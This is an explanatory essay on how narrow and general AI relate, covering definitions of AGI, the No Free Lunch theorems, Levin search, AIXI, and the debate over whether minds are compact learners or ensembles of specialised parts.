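# Can general AI exist without narrow AI, and does work on narrow AI lead to it?

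## What do "narrow" and "general" mean, and what is being asked?

Narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or filtering spam. General AI is a system that can learn and perform a wide range of tasks, including ones its makers did not prepare it for. Researchers have pursued both since the field began in the 1950s, and for most of that time only the narrow kind worked. They still disagree about how the two relate. Some hold that a general system must consist of narrow parts, and some think generality could come from a narrow system whose one job is to improve learning algorithms. Researchers also disagree about whether decades of work on chess, translation and image recognition brought general systems closer or only produced good programs for those tasks.

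### A chess program, a translator and a language model

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed rules its engineers wrote for searching through possible moves and scoring the positions at the end of the search. A modern translation system learns from examples instead of following rules that people wrote. A *learning algorithm*, meaning a procedure that turns data or experience into a system able to do a task, works through millions of French sentences paired with human translations into English. After each batch, it slightly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that the network's output moves closer to the human translations. The resulting network is the *trained model*.

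The word "general" can apply to the algorithm or to the model it produces, and a general algorithm can produce a narrow model. In AI100's *What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* (2021), a panel of Stanford University's hundred-year study of the field uses the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The method for producing AlphaGo was general, but the program could only play Go. Similarly, the translator's algorithm can produce a German–Polish model if it is given German and Polish sentences, but the French–English model still cannot translate Polish.

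Today's language models seem to be an exception. Developers train one network on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, then adapt it to many uses, which makes it a *foundation model*. The same network can translate, write code and play some chess.

A system's strengths depend heavily on its *task distribution*, meaning the range of tasks it trains on or faces in a test and the weight each task carries. A translator trained on nine parts parliamentary debate to one part recipes will probably handle debates better than recipes. The chess program's distribution is the positions that come up in games, while the language model's covers a large share of what people have written.

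No amount of data settles every case, though. In principle, a sentence missing from the translator's training data could have any translation, so the algorithm needs assumptions, called its *inductive bias*, that favor some answers over others before it has seen the data. For example, the designer of a chess network might build in the assumption that a cluster of pawns means much the same on either side of the board. If that is roughly right, the network needs fewer games to learn from, but if it is wrong, the network learns to misjudge positions. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule that gains in performance require assumptions about the target distribution.

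*Transfer* is improvement on one task that comes from training on another. For example, practice on French may also improve the translator's Spanish. If it makes the Spanish worse, that is negative transfer. To find out which has happened, researchers need a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A Spanish benchmark might have two thousand unseen sentences, human translations of each, and a formula that scores how well the system's output matches them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) says benchmarks have been a major driver of progress in AI because they are inexpensive to run and the same for everybody. But he also notes that winning models on the competition site Kaggle often fit their benchmark so closely that nobody can use them on the real problem it was meant to represent.

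### From problem solvers to "AGI"

Some of the earliest researchers aimed directly at generality. In *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958), Newell and Simon presented their work with J. Shaw on what became known as the General Problem Solver. A user gave the program a problem and a goal, and the program set up subgoals and worked through them. According to Middlesex University's *The General Problem Solver*, it solved quite a few logic problems this way. The mechanism was general, but a person still had to put each problem into symbols the program could handle. In a remark from the same year, quoted by Chollet, Friedberg said that people would have to either reduce translation or mathematics to a science so exact that they could tell a machine precisely what to do, or build a machine that did not need such instructions.

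For about three decades, most AI researchers told machines how to do tasks rather than having them learn. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined AI as the science of getting machines to do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. A collection of separate programs could satisfy that definition. Chollet recounts that textbooks often did not mention learning until the mid-1980s. Disappointment with the field also favored narrow work. From the early 1970s funders pressed for useful applications, and by the 1990s many researchers avoided talk of human-level machines and worked on problems with measurable results, such as speech recognition.

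Deep Blue won at chess without the general abilities that people use to play it. Newell had listed these abilities in 1973, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning, and the assumption was that a machine would need them too. What Deep Blue's builders learned applied to chess and similar board games and, on Chollet's reading, to nothing else.

Popular writing often uses "strong AI" to mean general AI, which has caused a good deal of confusion. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used the term for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really is a mind, with understanding of its own, rather than a useful tool for studying minds. His term is about whether a system has a mind, while "narrow" and "general" describe the range of tasks it can do. A chess program with a mind would be strong but still narrow, and a system could do every office job in the world without having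 one, which would make it general but, in Searle's terms, only a tool.

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, in a 1997 article on military technology. Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's article, coined it again in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and gives the book's definition, which includes the ability to learn to solve problems the systems "didn't know about at the time of their creation". Other definitions from the same circle describe AGI as doing what people can typically do and don't mention learning. The term has had both meanings ever since. Official documents sometimes use a more modest phrase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), for example, covers "general-purpose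 AI systems".

### What a system can do, and how fast it learns

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by exactly this split, between AI that can do tasks out of the box and AI that can learn to do them. (They themselves want to drop the word "general", partly because they think humans are not general either.)

The best-known definition of the can-do type comes from a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) rates a system on two dimensions. *Performance* is how well it does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, and *generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The rating does not depend on how the system achieves its results, or on whether it is conscious or has a body. A general system earns a level by reaching the threshold on most cognitive tasks, so it may perform far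 above that level on a few of them.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples (September 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
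| 4. Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero (board games) | none |

The right-hand column is out of date, as language models have improved a great deal since 2023, but the table still shows that depth and breadth vary independently. Deep Blue ranks above ChatGPT in depth and below it in breadth. Morris and colleagues list the language models of the time twice, as competent narrow AI for short essays and simple code and as emerging general AI overall.

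Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks belong on the list or what share of them a system must pass, only that the share will be very high and probably short of 100%. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the scheme's two columns for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five degrees of it. Their criticism seems right, because one system can be plainly less narrow than another even when neither is general. If Anyone Builds It notes in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* that Deep Blue could not play even checkers, whereas the algorithms behind AlphaGo also play excellent chess.

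For Chollet, skill is only the output of intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills across some range of tasks, given its starting knowledge and the amount of practice it gets. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks they didn't know about in advance, the more intelligent one is the one that becomes more skilled.

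He distrusts skill because developers can produce it with enough data or built-in knowledge. Suppose a lookup table stores every game situation it meets along with the right action, and treats a new situation like the nearest stored one. With enough data, this table can master any video game whose situations developers can generate without limit. But it never gets better at handling new situations, because its rule for deciding what counts as "near" is fixed from the start. Deep Blue's skill came instead from knowledge its engineers put in by hand.

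To make this precise, Chollet separates an *intelligent system* from the *skill program* it produces, roughly the learning algorithm and the trained model of the translation example. During training the system faces situations from a task, receives feedback and keeps producing revised skill programs. Then it drops out, and the last skill program faces the test alone. How much novelty the test involves is the task's generalization difficulty:

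GD = H(solution | training solution) / H(solution)

H(solution) is the length of the shortest computer program that does well enough to pass the test. The "training solution" is the shortest program that does as well as possible in training, and the numerator is how much code one must add to turn it into a program that passes the test. GD is zero if the training solution already passes, since the task then required no adaptation, and close to one if the training solution is useless as a starting point. A system gets credit for acquiring skill on tasks with high GD, and less credit the more prior knowledge and practice it needed.

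*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it grants that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the only correct one.

### One language model, two verdicts

Suppose a language model translates between forty languages, writes working code, drafts contracts and plays decent chess. If "general" refers to breadth of present performance, the model is general, and only its level is open to argument.

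Under Chollet's definition, none of that is strong evidence of generality, because the model trained on more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, including plenty of translations, code, contracts and chess games. A fair test would use a task that neither the model nor its developers have seen, such as a newly invented board game, and compare how many practice games the model and a person need. A model could do badly on this test and still know all its languages. It would then have a wide range of skills but a limited ability to learn new ones. A newborn child, by contrast, has almost no skills but a remarkable capacity to acquire them.

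The contrast is less sharp than it first looks, for two reasons. Morris and colleagues include learning new skills in their list of required tasks, because nobody can prepare a system for every use in advance. In principle, a model that could not learn at all would therefore fail their definition too, though in practice learning is one item among many and is hard to measure. Burnell and colleagues, in Google DeepMind's successor framework, divide general intelligence into ten faculties, including learning, and propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults on each. They found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for learning.

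The other complication is that language models have become harder to place in Chollet's scheme. In 2019 he classed the deep learning of the day as closely related to a lookup table, though he allowed that methods derived from it might generalize more strongly. The natural reading then was that the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. But he also gives a second example of an intelligent system, an engine that looks at a new puzzle and writes a program to solve it. Present-day language models write programs. Such a model is a broad and very expensive skill program when treated as the output of a training run, but it can also be seen as an intelligent system in its own right, since it reads a new problem and produces a solution. On that view, its years' worth of training text becomes the prior knowledge it starts with. Whether it deserves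 to be called general then depends partly on whether its training is counted as part of the system.

### Composition, self-application, inheritance

"Can general AI exist without narrow AI?" could mean whether general AI can work without narrow AI systems as parts, or whether it can be built without narrow AI having come first. A third possible meaning, whether general AI can exist without narrow AI systems to build it, tends to be confused with the other two.

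*Composition* is about what a general system is made of. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* sets out two hypotheses, that a compact method works across domains or that efficient general intelligence is many narrow optimisers combined. Psychology has a much older version of this dispute, over whether the mind is a collection of special-purpose mechanisms or a blank slate. Chollet thinks both views are probably wrong.

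*Self-application* is the use of a program to improve learning algorithms. Such a program would have only one job, as a chess program does, but if it did that job well enough, the algorithm it produced might be general. Chollet comes close to this idea when he argues that skill at a single task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is a "meta-task" of acquiring skills across a broad range. Much of the dispute is about whether such a task should still be called "narrow".

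*Inheritance* is the historical and causal question of whether work on narrow tasks, including its hardware, software and benchmarks, moves the field towards general systems. Towards Data Science's *No, you can't get from Narrow AI to AGI* argues that it doesn't, because a narrow system relies on its designer's intelligence to solve one well-defined problem. Chollet writes that there is "no clear path from the specific to the general". AlphaGo is an awkward case for both views, since its method extended beyond Go, the game its makers built it for.

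A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. If composition is true, a general system has to be a bundle of specialised parts, but those parts might still need to develop together, each fitted to the rest. In that case, connecting Deep Blue to a translation program would bring general AI no closer, and the inheritance question would stay open. Inheritance could be true because researchers working on translation found a network design that later served a general model, but that model need not contain a translation program or any other separable part.

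Self-application is also a separate question. A program that improves algorithms could discover a single compact learner with no narrow components, and the program itself would not be part of that learner. Self-application could also be possible but play no role, if people reach general AI first by improving the algorithms themselves. And narrow work could help without any program improving a learning algorithm, for instance if its revenue paid for better chips.

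The questions also call for different evidence. The composition question requires looking inside systems that are already fairly general, including brains. The self-application question requires experiments in which programs search for better algorithms, and tests of whether those algorithms work beyond the tasks used in the search. The inheritance question requires a history of who borrowed what from whom, and some judgement about what would have happened otherwise, which is the hardest part to establish.

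## Is an all-purpose learning algorithm possible in theory?

The simplest route to general AI would be a single learning algorithm that works on any task. The No Free Lunch theorems of the 1990s imply that no learning algorithm beats any other on average across all possible problems. Yet computer scientists have also described algorithms that provably handle an enormous range of problems without containing knowledge about any of them. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about which problems count.

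### The No Free Lunch theorems

In 1996, David Wolpert proved the no free lunch theorem for learning from examples. Suppose every example has one of two labels, such as spam or not spam, and a learner sees some of the labels and has to predict the rest. Averaged over every possible way of labeling the examples, every learner gets exactly 50% of its predictions right, the same as flipping a coin (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*).

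Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a counterpart for search problems, where an algorithm tries one point after another in the hope of finding a high or low value. Let f be the function that gives each point its value, and let d be the list of values an algorithm has found after m tries. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂:

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

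Each term is the probability that the algorithm finds exactly the values d when the function is f, and the sum runs over every possible f. So any measure of success based on the values found has the same average for both algorithms. For example, a program that always moves to the highest neighboring point is no better at finding a maximum, on average, than one that always moves to the lowest. An algorithm that does better than random search on some problems must also do worse on others.

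The proof assumes finitely many points and values, which is true on any digital computer. It counts only the distinct points an algorithm tries, so revisiting a point adds nothing to the count, and running time is left out. Its most important assumption is that every function counts equally.

Goldblum and colleagues also describe a version of the theorem that doesn't rely on an average. It says that for every learner there is some task on which it will probably do badly while another learner does perfectly. This is true regardless of which problems are common, so no algorithm can be good at everything. But the task on which a given learner does badly may be one that nobody will ever encounter.

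### Three emails and eight possible answers

A small example shows why the averages are equal. A spam filter has to label three emails, A, B and C, as spam (1) or not spam (0), so there are eight possible sets of correct labels. The filter learns A's label and predicts the other two. The table gives the number of correct predictions for three rules: give B and C the same label as A, give them the opposite label, or always answer 0.

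| Correct labels of A, B, C | Same as A | Opposite of A | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 16** | **8** | **8** | **8** |

A cleverer rule would not help. When A is 0, four rows remain, and B and C are each 0 in two of them and 1 in the other two. The label of A therefore carries no information about the others, and any prediction is right half the time. The rules match in more than average accuracy, since across all eight rows each rule gets both emails right in two, one right in four and neither right in two. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives the general result that, for each level of error, every algorithm has that error in the same number of possible situations.

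Suppose that A and B come from the same sender, and that emails from one sender always have the same label. Only four rows are still possible: 0,0,0; 0,0,1; 1,1,0; and 1,1,1. "Same as A" now gets six predictions out of eight right, "always 0" gets four and "opposite of A" gets two. "Same as A" does best because its inductive bias happens to fit these emails. If A and B always had opposite labels, "opposite of A" would get six right and "same as A" would get two.

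"Same as A" can do better than chance even if every row is possible. If the two rows in which all three labels agree each had a probability of 1/4, and the other six had 1/12 each, it would be right two-thirds of the time. Wolpert and Macready describe an algorithm's average performance as depending on its alignment with the probabilities of the problems it is given. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) presents the same idea for learning from examples as an inner product, a sum with one term for each possible function. Each term is the function's probability multiplied by a number that depends on the algorithm.

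### Why the theorems do not rule out general AI

Nobody needs a system that does equally well on all functions, because almost all of them are noise. Goldblum and colleagues make this precise using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given piece of data. A trillion zeros have very low complexity, since a short loop can print them. But nearly all strings have no program much shorter than themselves, and at most about one in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more. Similarly, a problem drawn at random from all possible problems will almost certainly contain no pattern to learn.

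Goldblum and colleagues prove a No Free Lunch theorem of their own. When the labels are random and the dataset is large enough, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than chance, because a classifier that predicted the labels well could be used to compress them, and random labels can't be compressed. The researchers also trained networks on a range of real tables and photographs, and found that these labels usually can be. For most of the datasets, the compressed network plus a list of corrections took up much less space than the labels alone.

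Real data unsurprisingly have patterns, but it is a stronger claim that data from unrelated fields have enough in common for one learner to exploit them all. To test this, the researchers took tables about subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column, and gave the images to a network designed for photographs. The network still predicted well, even though its built-in assumption that neighboring pixels are related was useless here. A mathematical guarantee based only on how far the trained network could be compressed accounted for most of its accuracy.

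Another experiment used number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that the language model GPT-3 gave a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. Larger versions of GPT-3 favored simple sequences more strongly. GPT-3 could have learned this preference from its training text, so the researchers also generated sequences of two symbols using untrained networks with random settings. These networks produced repetitive sequences far more often than irregular ones, so some of the bias towards simplicity apparently exists before training.

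These are toy sequences, and favoring 0, 1, 0, 1 is far from learning medicine. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that transformers, the network design behind most language models, spend a limited amount of computation on each input, so they cannot carry out many simple procedures that would generalize well. The bias of real networks therefore only roughly matches simplicity in Kolmogorov's sense. Still, the results show that No Free Lunch alone does not justify specialised systems. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the theorem in favor of specialisation, but it supports their case only if the tasks people care about share little structure.

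The choice among specialized learners can also be automated. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if a procedure tested 100 million candidate models on 20,000 held-out examples and kept the best, there would be a more than 99% chance that the chosen model's measured error was within 3.4 percentage points of its true error. This works only if new examples resemble the old ones. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* argues that scientists in general, by trusting tests on held-out data, implicitly favor some functions over others, and that it is very hard to write down which ones.

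### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin published an algorithm that needs no knowledge of a problem except a quick way to check answers. For example, it can find the factors of a large number, because multiplying them together is a quick check. The algorithm runs every possible program at once and gives a program of length l bits a share of 2^(−l) of the computing time, so each extra bit halves a program's share. It checks each answer the programs produce and stops at the first correct one. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) compares the algorithm's time bound with those of later variants.

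*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes a version that a person could run by hand. Program 1 gets every second step, and each later program gets every second step left over by the programs before it, so the order begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4.

If some program p of length l(p) can find the answer and check it in time t, Levin's search will finish within

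2^(l(p)) × t

The multiplier depends on the program but not on the size of the number being factored. As the numbers grow, the search time therefore grows no faster than the running time of the best possible factoring program, even if nobody has thought of it yet.

The multiplier is roughly 10^30 for a program of only 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters. If that program needed one second to run, the bound on the search time would be trillions of times the age of the universe. Most useful programs are much longer than 100 bits. Hutter notes that researchers have nevertheless applied Levin search successfully to some small problems.

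Many tasks also have no quick check. Hutter's own algorithm replaces the check with a proof. It spends 10% of its time going through all possible mathematical proofs, looking for ones that show a program solves the problem within some time limit. It spends another 10% working out those limits, and the remaining 80% running whichever proven program currently has the lowest one. For large enough problems, this takes at most about five times as long as the time limit of the fastest program that anyone could prove correct, provided the limit itself is quick to compute. But the fixed cost of finding the proof grows exponentially with the proof's length, and Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous". (Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would use a similar proof search to rewrite its own code.)

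Hutter says his algorithm does not help with poorly specified problems, which include many of the problems people want AI to solve. For example, to prove that a program recognises cats in photographs, someone would first have to formally define what a cat looks like.

### AIXI and the Legg–Hutter measure

AIXI, which Hutter also devised, is a design for an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings. In each cycle the agent takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well it is doing. The environment could be a maze, a poker table or a laboratory. AIXI assumes only that some computer program could generate the environment's responses, and chooses each action as follows:

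1. List every program that could be producing the observations and rewards.
2. Discard those that contradict what has happened so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2^(−length), so that shorter ones count for more.
4. Use these weights to work out the expected reward of every possible plan for the next m cycles, allowing for later choices to depend on what happens in between.
5. Take the first action of the best plan, then start again with the new observation.

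The weighting is a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. An example in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Hutter, shows why such a rule is necessary. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers, followed by 58. Both rules fit the data, and the only reason to prefer 10 is that its rule is simpler.

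Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, prove a guarantee for AIXI's predictions. Add up the expected squared errors in its predicted probabilities over its whole life, however long. If K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the true environment μ, the total is at most

K(μ) × ln 2

For an environment with a 1,000-bit description, that comes to about 693. Since the total is finite, the errors must eventually shrink towards zero in any environment, even without built-in knowledge of it. According to *Universal Intelligence*, Hutter had also proved that AIXI's performance approaches the best possible in every environment where a general agent can achieve this.

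All of this is consistent with No Free Lunch. Suppose the environment produces a million random bits. Its description is then about a million bits long, so the guarantee allows a total error of about 693,000. A learner that gave each bit a 50% chance of being 1 would have a total error of 500,000, so the guarantee is worthless in this environment. AIXI does well in environments with short descriptions, but its guarantee is of little use in the patternless ones that dominate a uniform average.

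Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, the sum runs over all computable environments in which the total reward cannot exceed 1, and V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. The environments cannot all have equal weight, because there are infinitely many. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction. Deep Blue scores very low because it succeeds in one fairly complex environment and fails in trivial ones. Even a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward scores higher than Deep Blue.

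The weights are also the most questionable part of the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the formula. One difficulty is that the weights fall steeply as descriptions get longer. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 2^990 times as much as one that takes 1,000. An agent could therefore excel at everything people care about and still score low because it failed at some very simple games.

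The length of a description also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter argue that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, and only a few if both languages are reasonable. But a language with chess built in as a single instruction would make chess one of the simplest environments. So AIXI, like any other learner, has an inductive bias, which comes from the choice of language.

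No computer can run AIXI, because AIXI relies on Kolmogorov complexity, which is not computable. A program can at best get closer and closer to AIXI's choices, with no way to determine how close it is. Hutter's time-limited version considers only agent programs of up to l bits and t steps per cycle, but its computing time per cycle is still on the order of t × 2^l. The universal intelligence measure has the same problem. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that it does not translate easily into a practical test, and they propose an approximation.

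### What a computable version achieved

Veness and colleagues built the first practical agent based directly on AIXI by replacing its two impossible steps. The agent samples possible futures instead of considering every plan, and concentrates mostly on the promising ones, a method already used in Go programs. It also considers only *prediction suffix trees*, which predict the next bit of experience from the most recent bits, instead of every program. An efficient algorithm averages over all trees up to a fixed depth and gives more weight to smaller ones, which preserves some of AIXI's bias toward simplicity.

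The agent was tested on small mazes, noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and several other games. It was given only strings of bits, not the rules. It matched or beat two other general-purpose learners in every comparison, and came close to the best possible score on eight of the nine problems. It needed 2,500 cycles of experience for one of the mazes, half a million for noughts and crosses against an opponent who moved at random, and five million for the poker game. Choosing a move took between a tenth of a second and 13 seconds on an ordinary workstation.

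The ninth problem was a version of the arcade game Pac-Man in which the agent could not see the whole maze. The game has about 10^60 possible states. The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run away from ghosts, though it never learned to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

This is real generality, but on a very small scale and with some human help. The researchers set the depth of the trees and the number of steps to plan ahead for each game, and they had to add a rule for trying random actions because the theoretically correct way to explore took too much computation. They also say it is unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound, which can't be predicted from the last few dozen bits of experience. The systems that later did well on images, text and tables were neural networks, which have a looser bias towards simplicity and no comparable guarantee.

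### Narrow programs in disguise?

Levin's search runs every program, so its list includes chess and factoring programs from the start. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* therefore argues that AIXI and its approximations are not compact, even if their own descriptions are short. On this view, they are general only in the sense that they include every specialized program, as a warehouse might contain every possible tool.

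However, nobody has to build the tools. A few lines of code that count upwards in binary will list every program, and the list would be the same in a world without chess. The information about which program suits which problem comes from checking the answers or, in AIXI's case, from the history of observations, not from the list.

A system made up of a translator, a chess program and a face recogniser can no longer recognise faces if someone removes the face recogniser. Levin's search, however, does not need any particular program on its list. If someone deleted the shortest factoring program, the search would eventually reach another that does the same thing with a few redundant instructions. If the replacement were ten bits longer and equally fast, the time bound would be about a thousand times higher, but the search could still solve all the same problems.

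Not all the programs are narrow, since the list includes every general learner that anyone could write. Hutter notes that one universal search will at some point be running another. The objection fits AIXI even less well, because the programs it averages over describe possible environments, such as a maze, but don't work out how to act in them. AIXI uses a single planning procedure to choose all its actions, whichever descriptions carry the most weight.

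The objection is stronger when it concerns speed. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* requires *efficient* performance across many domains, and these algorithms are general because they exclude no hypotheses, which also makes them so slow. Veness and colleagues got a usable agent only by excluding nearly all hypotheses, so it could learn only what a suffix tree can represent. A general algorithm therefore does not need specialised parts if it has unlimited computation, but the theorems do not establish whether it needs them to run at a reasonable speed.

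## Are general intelligences made of specialised parts?

To be useful, a general system has to produce answers in a reasonable time. *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* describes two ways it might do this across many fields. Under the *compact hypothesis*, a single efficient method works in every field that matters in practice, and AI improves as people refine that method. Under the *ensemble hypothesis*, a single method for all these fields either doesn't exist or is too slow to be useful. General intelligence then consists of many narrow optimisers (procedures that each search for good answers to one kind of problem) and machinery that selects the right ones and combines their results.

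The optimisers in an ensemble need not match tasks one to one. For example, a routine for judging distance could help with both parking a car and catching a ball. The system also doesn't have to store all its optimisers in advance, since it could generate a new one for a new kind of problem.

### What each hypothesis predicts about transfer

Suppose a forecasting system gets better at predicting the weather. Under the compact hypothesis, it should also get better at predicting elections, because it uses the same method for both. Under the ensemble hypothesis, its election forecasts may not change, and the only way to become good at everything is to learn everything. The post concludes that investment in smarter systems would achieve much less in an ensemble world, because each improvement would help in only one field. A commenter asked why an AI couldn't just learn all the fields, especially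 if many copies can work in parallel.

If Anyone Builds It illustrates the two kinds of knowledge with Alice, who moves to a new town and memorises the route to each place she needs, and Beth, who studies a map. The map gives Beth something closer to a single method than Alice's ensemble of routes. Alice may be faster on her own routes, but Beth can drive to an address she has never visited or find a way around rush-hour traffic.

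Even so, Beth's map is useless in the next town. She can still use her ability to learn from maps there, which is a different kind of transfer from the one in the forecasting example. Another commenter on the post made a similar point by distinguishing three kinds of agent: one that applies the same process to every task without adapting, one with a fixed toolkit of special-purpose processes, and a toolmaker that builds such processes as it needs them. The post's author replied that the ensemble hypothesis was mostly about the toolmaker, because the world contains too many kinds of problem for a fixed toolkit.

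This makes the prediction about transfer less clear-cut. A better toolmaker would learn every later subject faster, but it would be no better at the subjects it already knew. An agent with a single method would still pick up some knowledge that doesn't transfer, since facts about particular chess positions don't help in Go. Finding no immediate transfer from one task to another therefore can't rule out a general learner. Researchers would also have to check whether practice on the first task makes the second quicker to learn.

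The post also argues that the more structure the world has, the more likely a compact method is to exist. That doesn't follow, as the same commenter showed by comparing optimisation to a search for high ground. A plain with a hundred tall spikes has plenty of structure to exploit, but a searcher has to find each spike separately. The world could be like that, with simple laws but many local accidents. In that case the best approach might be a general way of learning specialised methods.

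### What would make the parts add up?

In a 2010 online forum, a commenter called komponisto described building general AI as a "fairly concrete" problem of assembling thousands to millions of narrow components. He thought the full design would be too complicated for a small group to hold in their heads, so he didn't expect anyone to invent general AI in a basement through one brilliant insight. Someone asked in reply what would happen once somebody had the thousand components, "besides 'then a miracle occurs'". Komponisto answered that the machine would have so many abilities, such as playing chess, walking and booking flights, that its total effect on the world would match a person's. A version with only 900 components, he said, would be more like a chess-playing squirrel that could search the web.

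Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, then asked whether a thousand cooperating animal species would match a human's capabilities, and what would be missing if they didn't. Komponisto said they would, if a powerful enough optimisation process determined how they cooperated. Some readers took this to mean that the machine would need a clever controller inside it, which would make the answer circular. Komponisto explained that he meant the process that builds the machine, such as a team of programmers or natural selection.

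That clears up the circularity but concedes a good deal. Another participant doubted that an archer fish's aim and a chameleon's independently moving eyes would ever combine to produce the ability to read. If they could, it would be mostly because of how they were connected, which a list of abilities doesn't describe. Komponisto's squirrel example suggests that generality grows steadily with the number of components, but in his later answer it depends on how well they fit together.

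*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a forum post from 2014, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. Suppose a mind has social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, and its power is the product of the three scores. A mind with scores of 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500, and so does one with 5, 100 and 5. If the two minds could combine without loss, the result would score 100, 100 and 5, with a power of 50,000. But in the example they interfere with each other, and the combined mind scores only 21, 21 and 5. Its power is 2,205, less than either mind had alone.

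A commenter pointed out that the *weighted majority algorithm*, which weights each predictor by its record, is already a very good way to combine predictors of the same thing. The post's author replied that this doesn't help with predictors in different areas. It isn't obvious what a program for social conversation and a program for predicting share prices should send each other, or how to automate the design of that connection. In principle, every prediction problem reduces to predicting a string of ones and zeros, so there is only one area, but people don't learn social skills that way.

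### Evidence from brains

Damage to one region of the visual cortex can leave an adult unable to tell faces apart, a condition called *prosopagnosia*. The patient can usually still recognise objects. In a much rarer condition, people can recognise faces but not objects. Each ability can survive without the other, which would be strange if both relied on a single all-purpose image recogniser. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* treats this as some of the best evidence that human intelligence is an ensemble of specialised parts.

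The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby applied the same idea to the whole mind. In their view, often called massive modularity, the mind is a "crowded zoo" of programs that evolved for separate problems, such as finding food, choosing a mate and watching for predators. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* takes nearly the opposite position, proposing that genes provide the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits, and that people learn everything else.

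In the most striking evidence for this universal-learner view, Sharma and colleagues (2000) redirected nerve fibres from the eyes of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed the edge-detecting features typical of visual cortex and worked as visual cortex, though less well than normal. Similarly, some blind people find their way around by making clicks and listening for the echoes. Brain scans by Thaler and colleagues (2011) showed that they process the echoes mainly in what would otherwise be visual cortex, which evolution can't have prepared for that task.

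The size of the genome supports the same conclusion. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, far too many for genes to specify individually. Genes can specify each connection in a worm with a few hundred neurons, but in a large brain they apparently specify whole regions, which then grow by repeating a simple pattern. The primary visual area has around 200 million neurons, and *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* says there is no reason to think its starting design is more complicated than any other region's.

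The face deficits are compatible with all this. They occur in adults, after decades of looking at faces, and children recover much better from the same damage. If a general learner had gradually devoted one patch of cortex to faces, losing that patch would have the same effect as losing an inborn face program.

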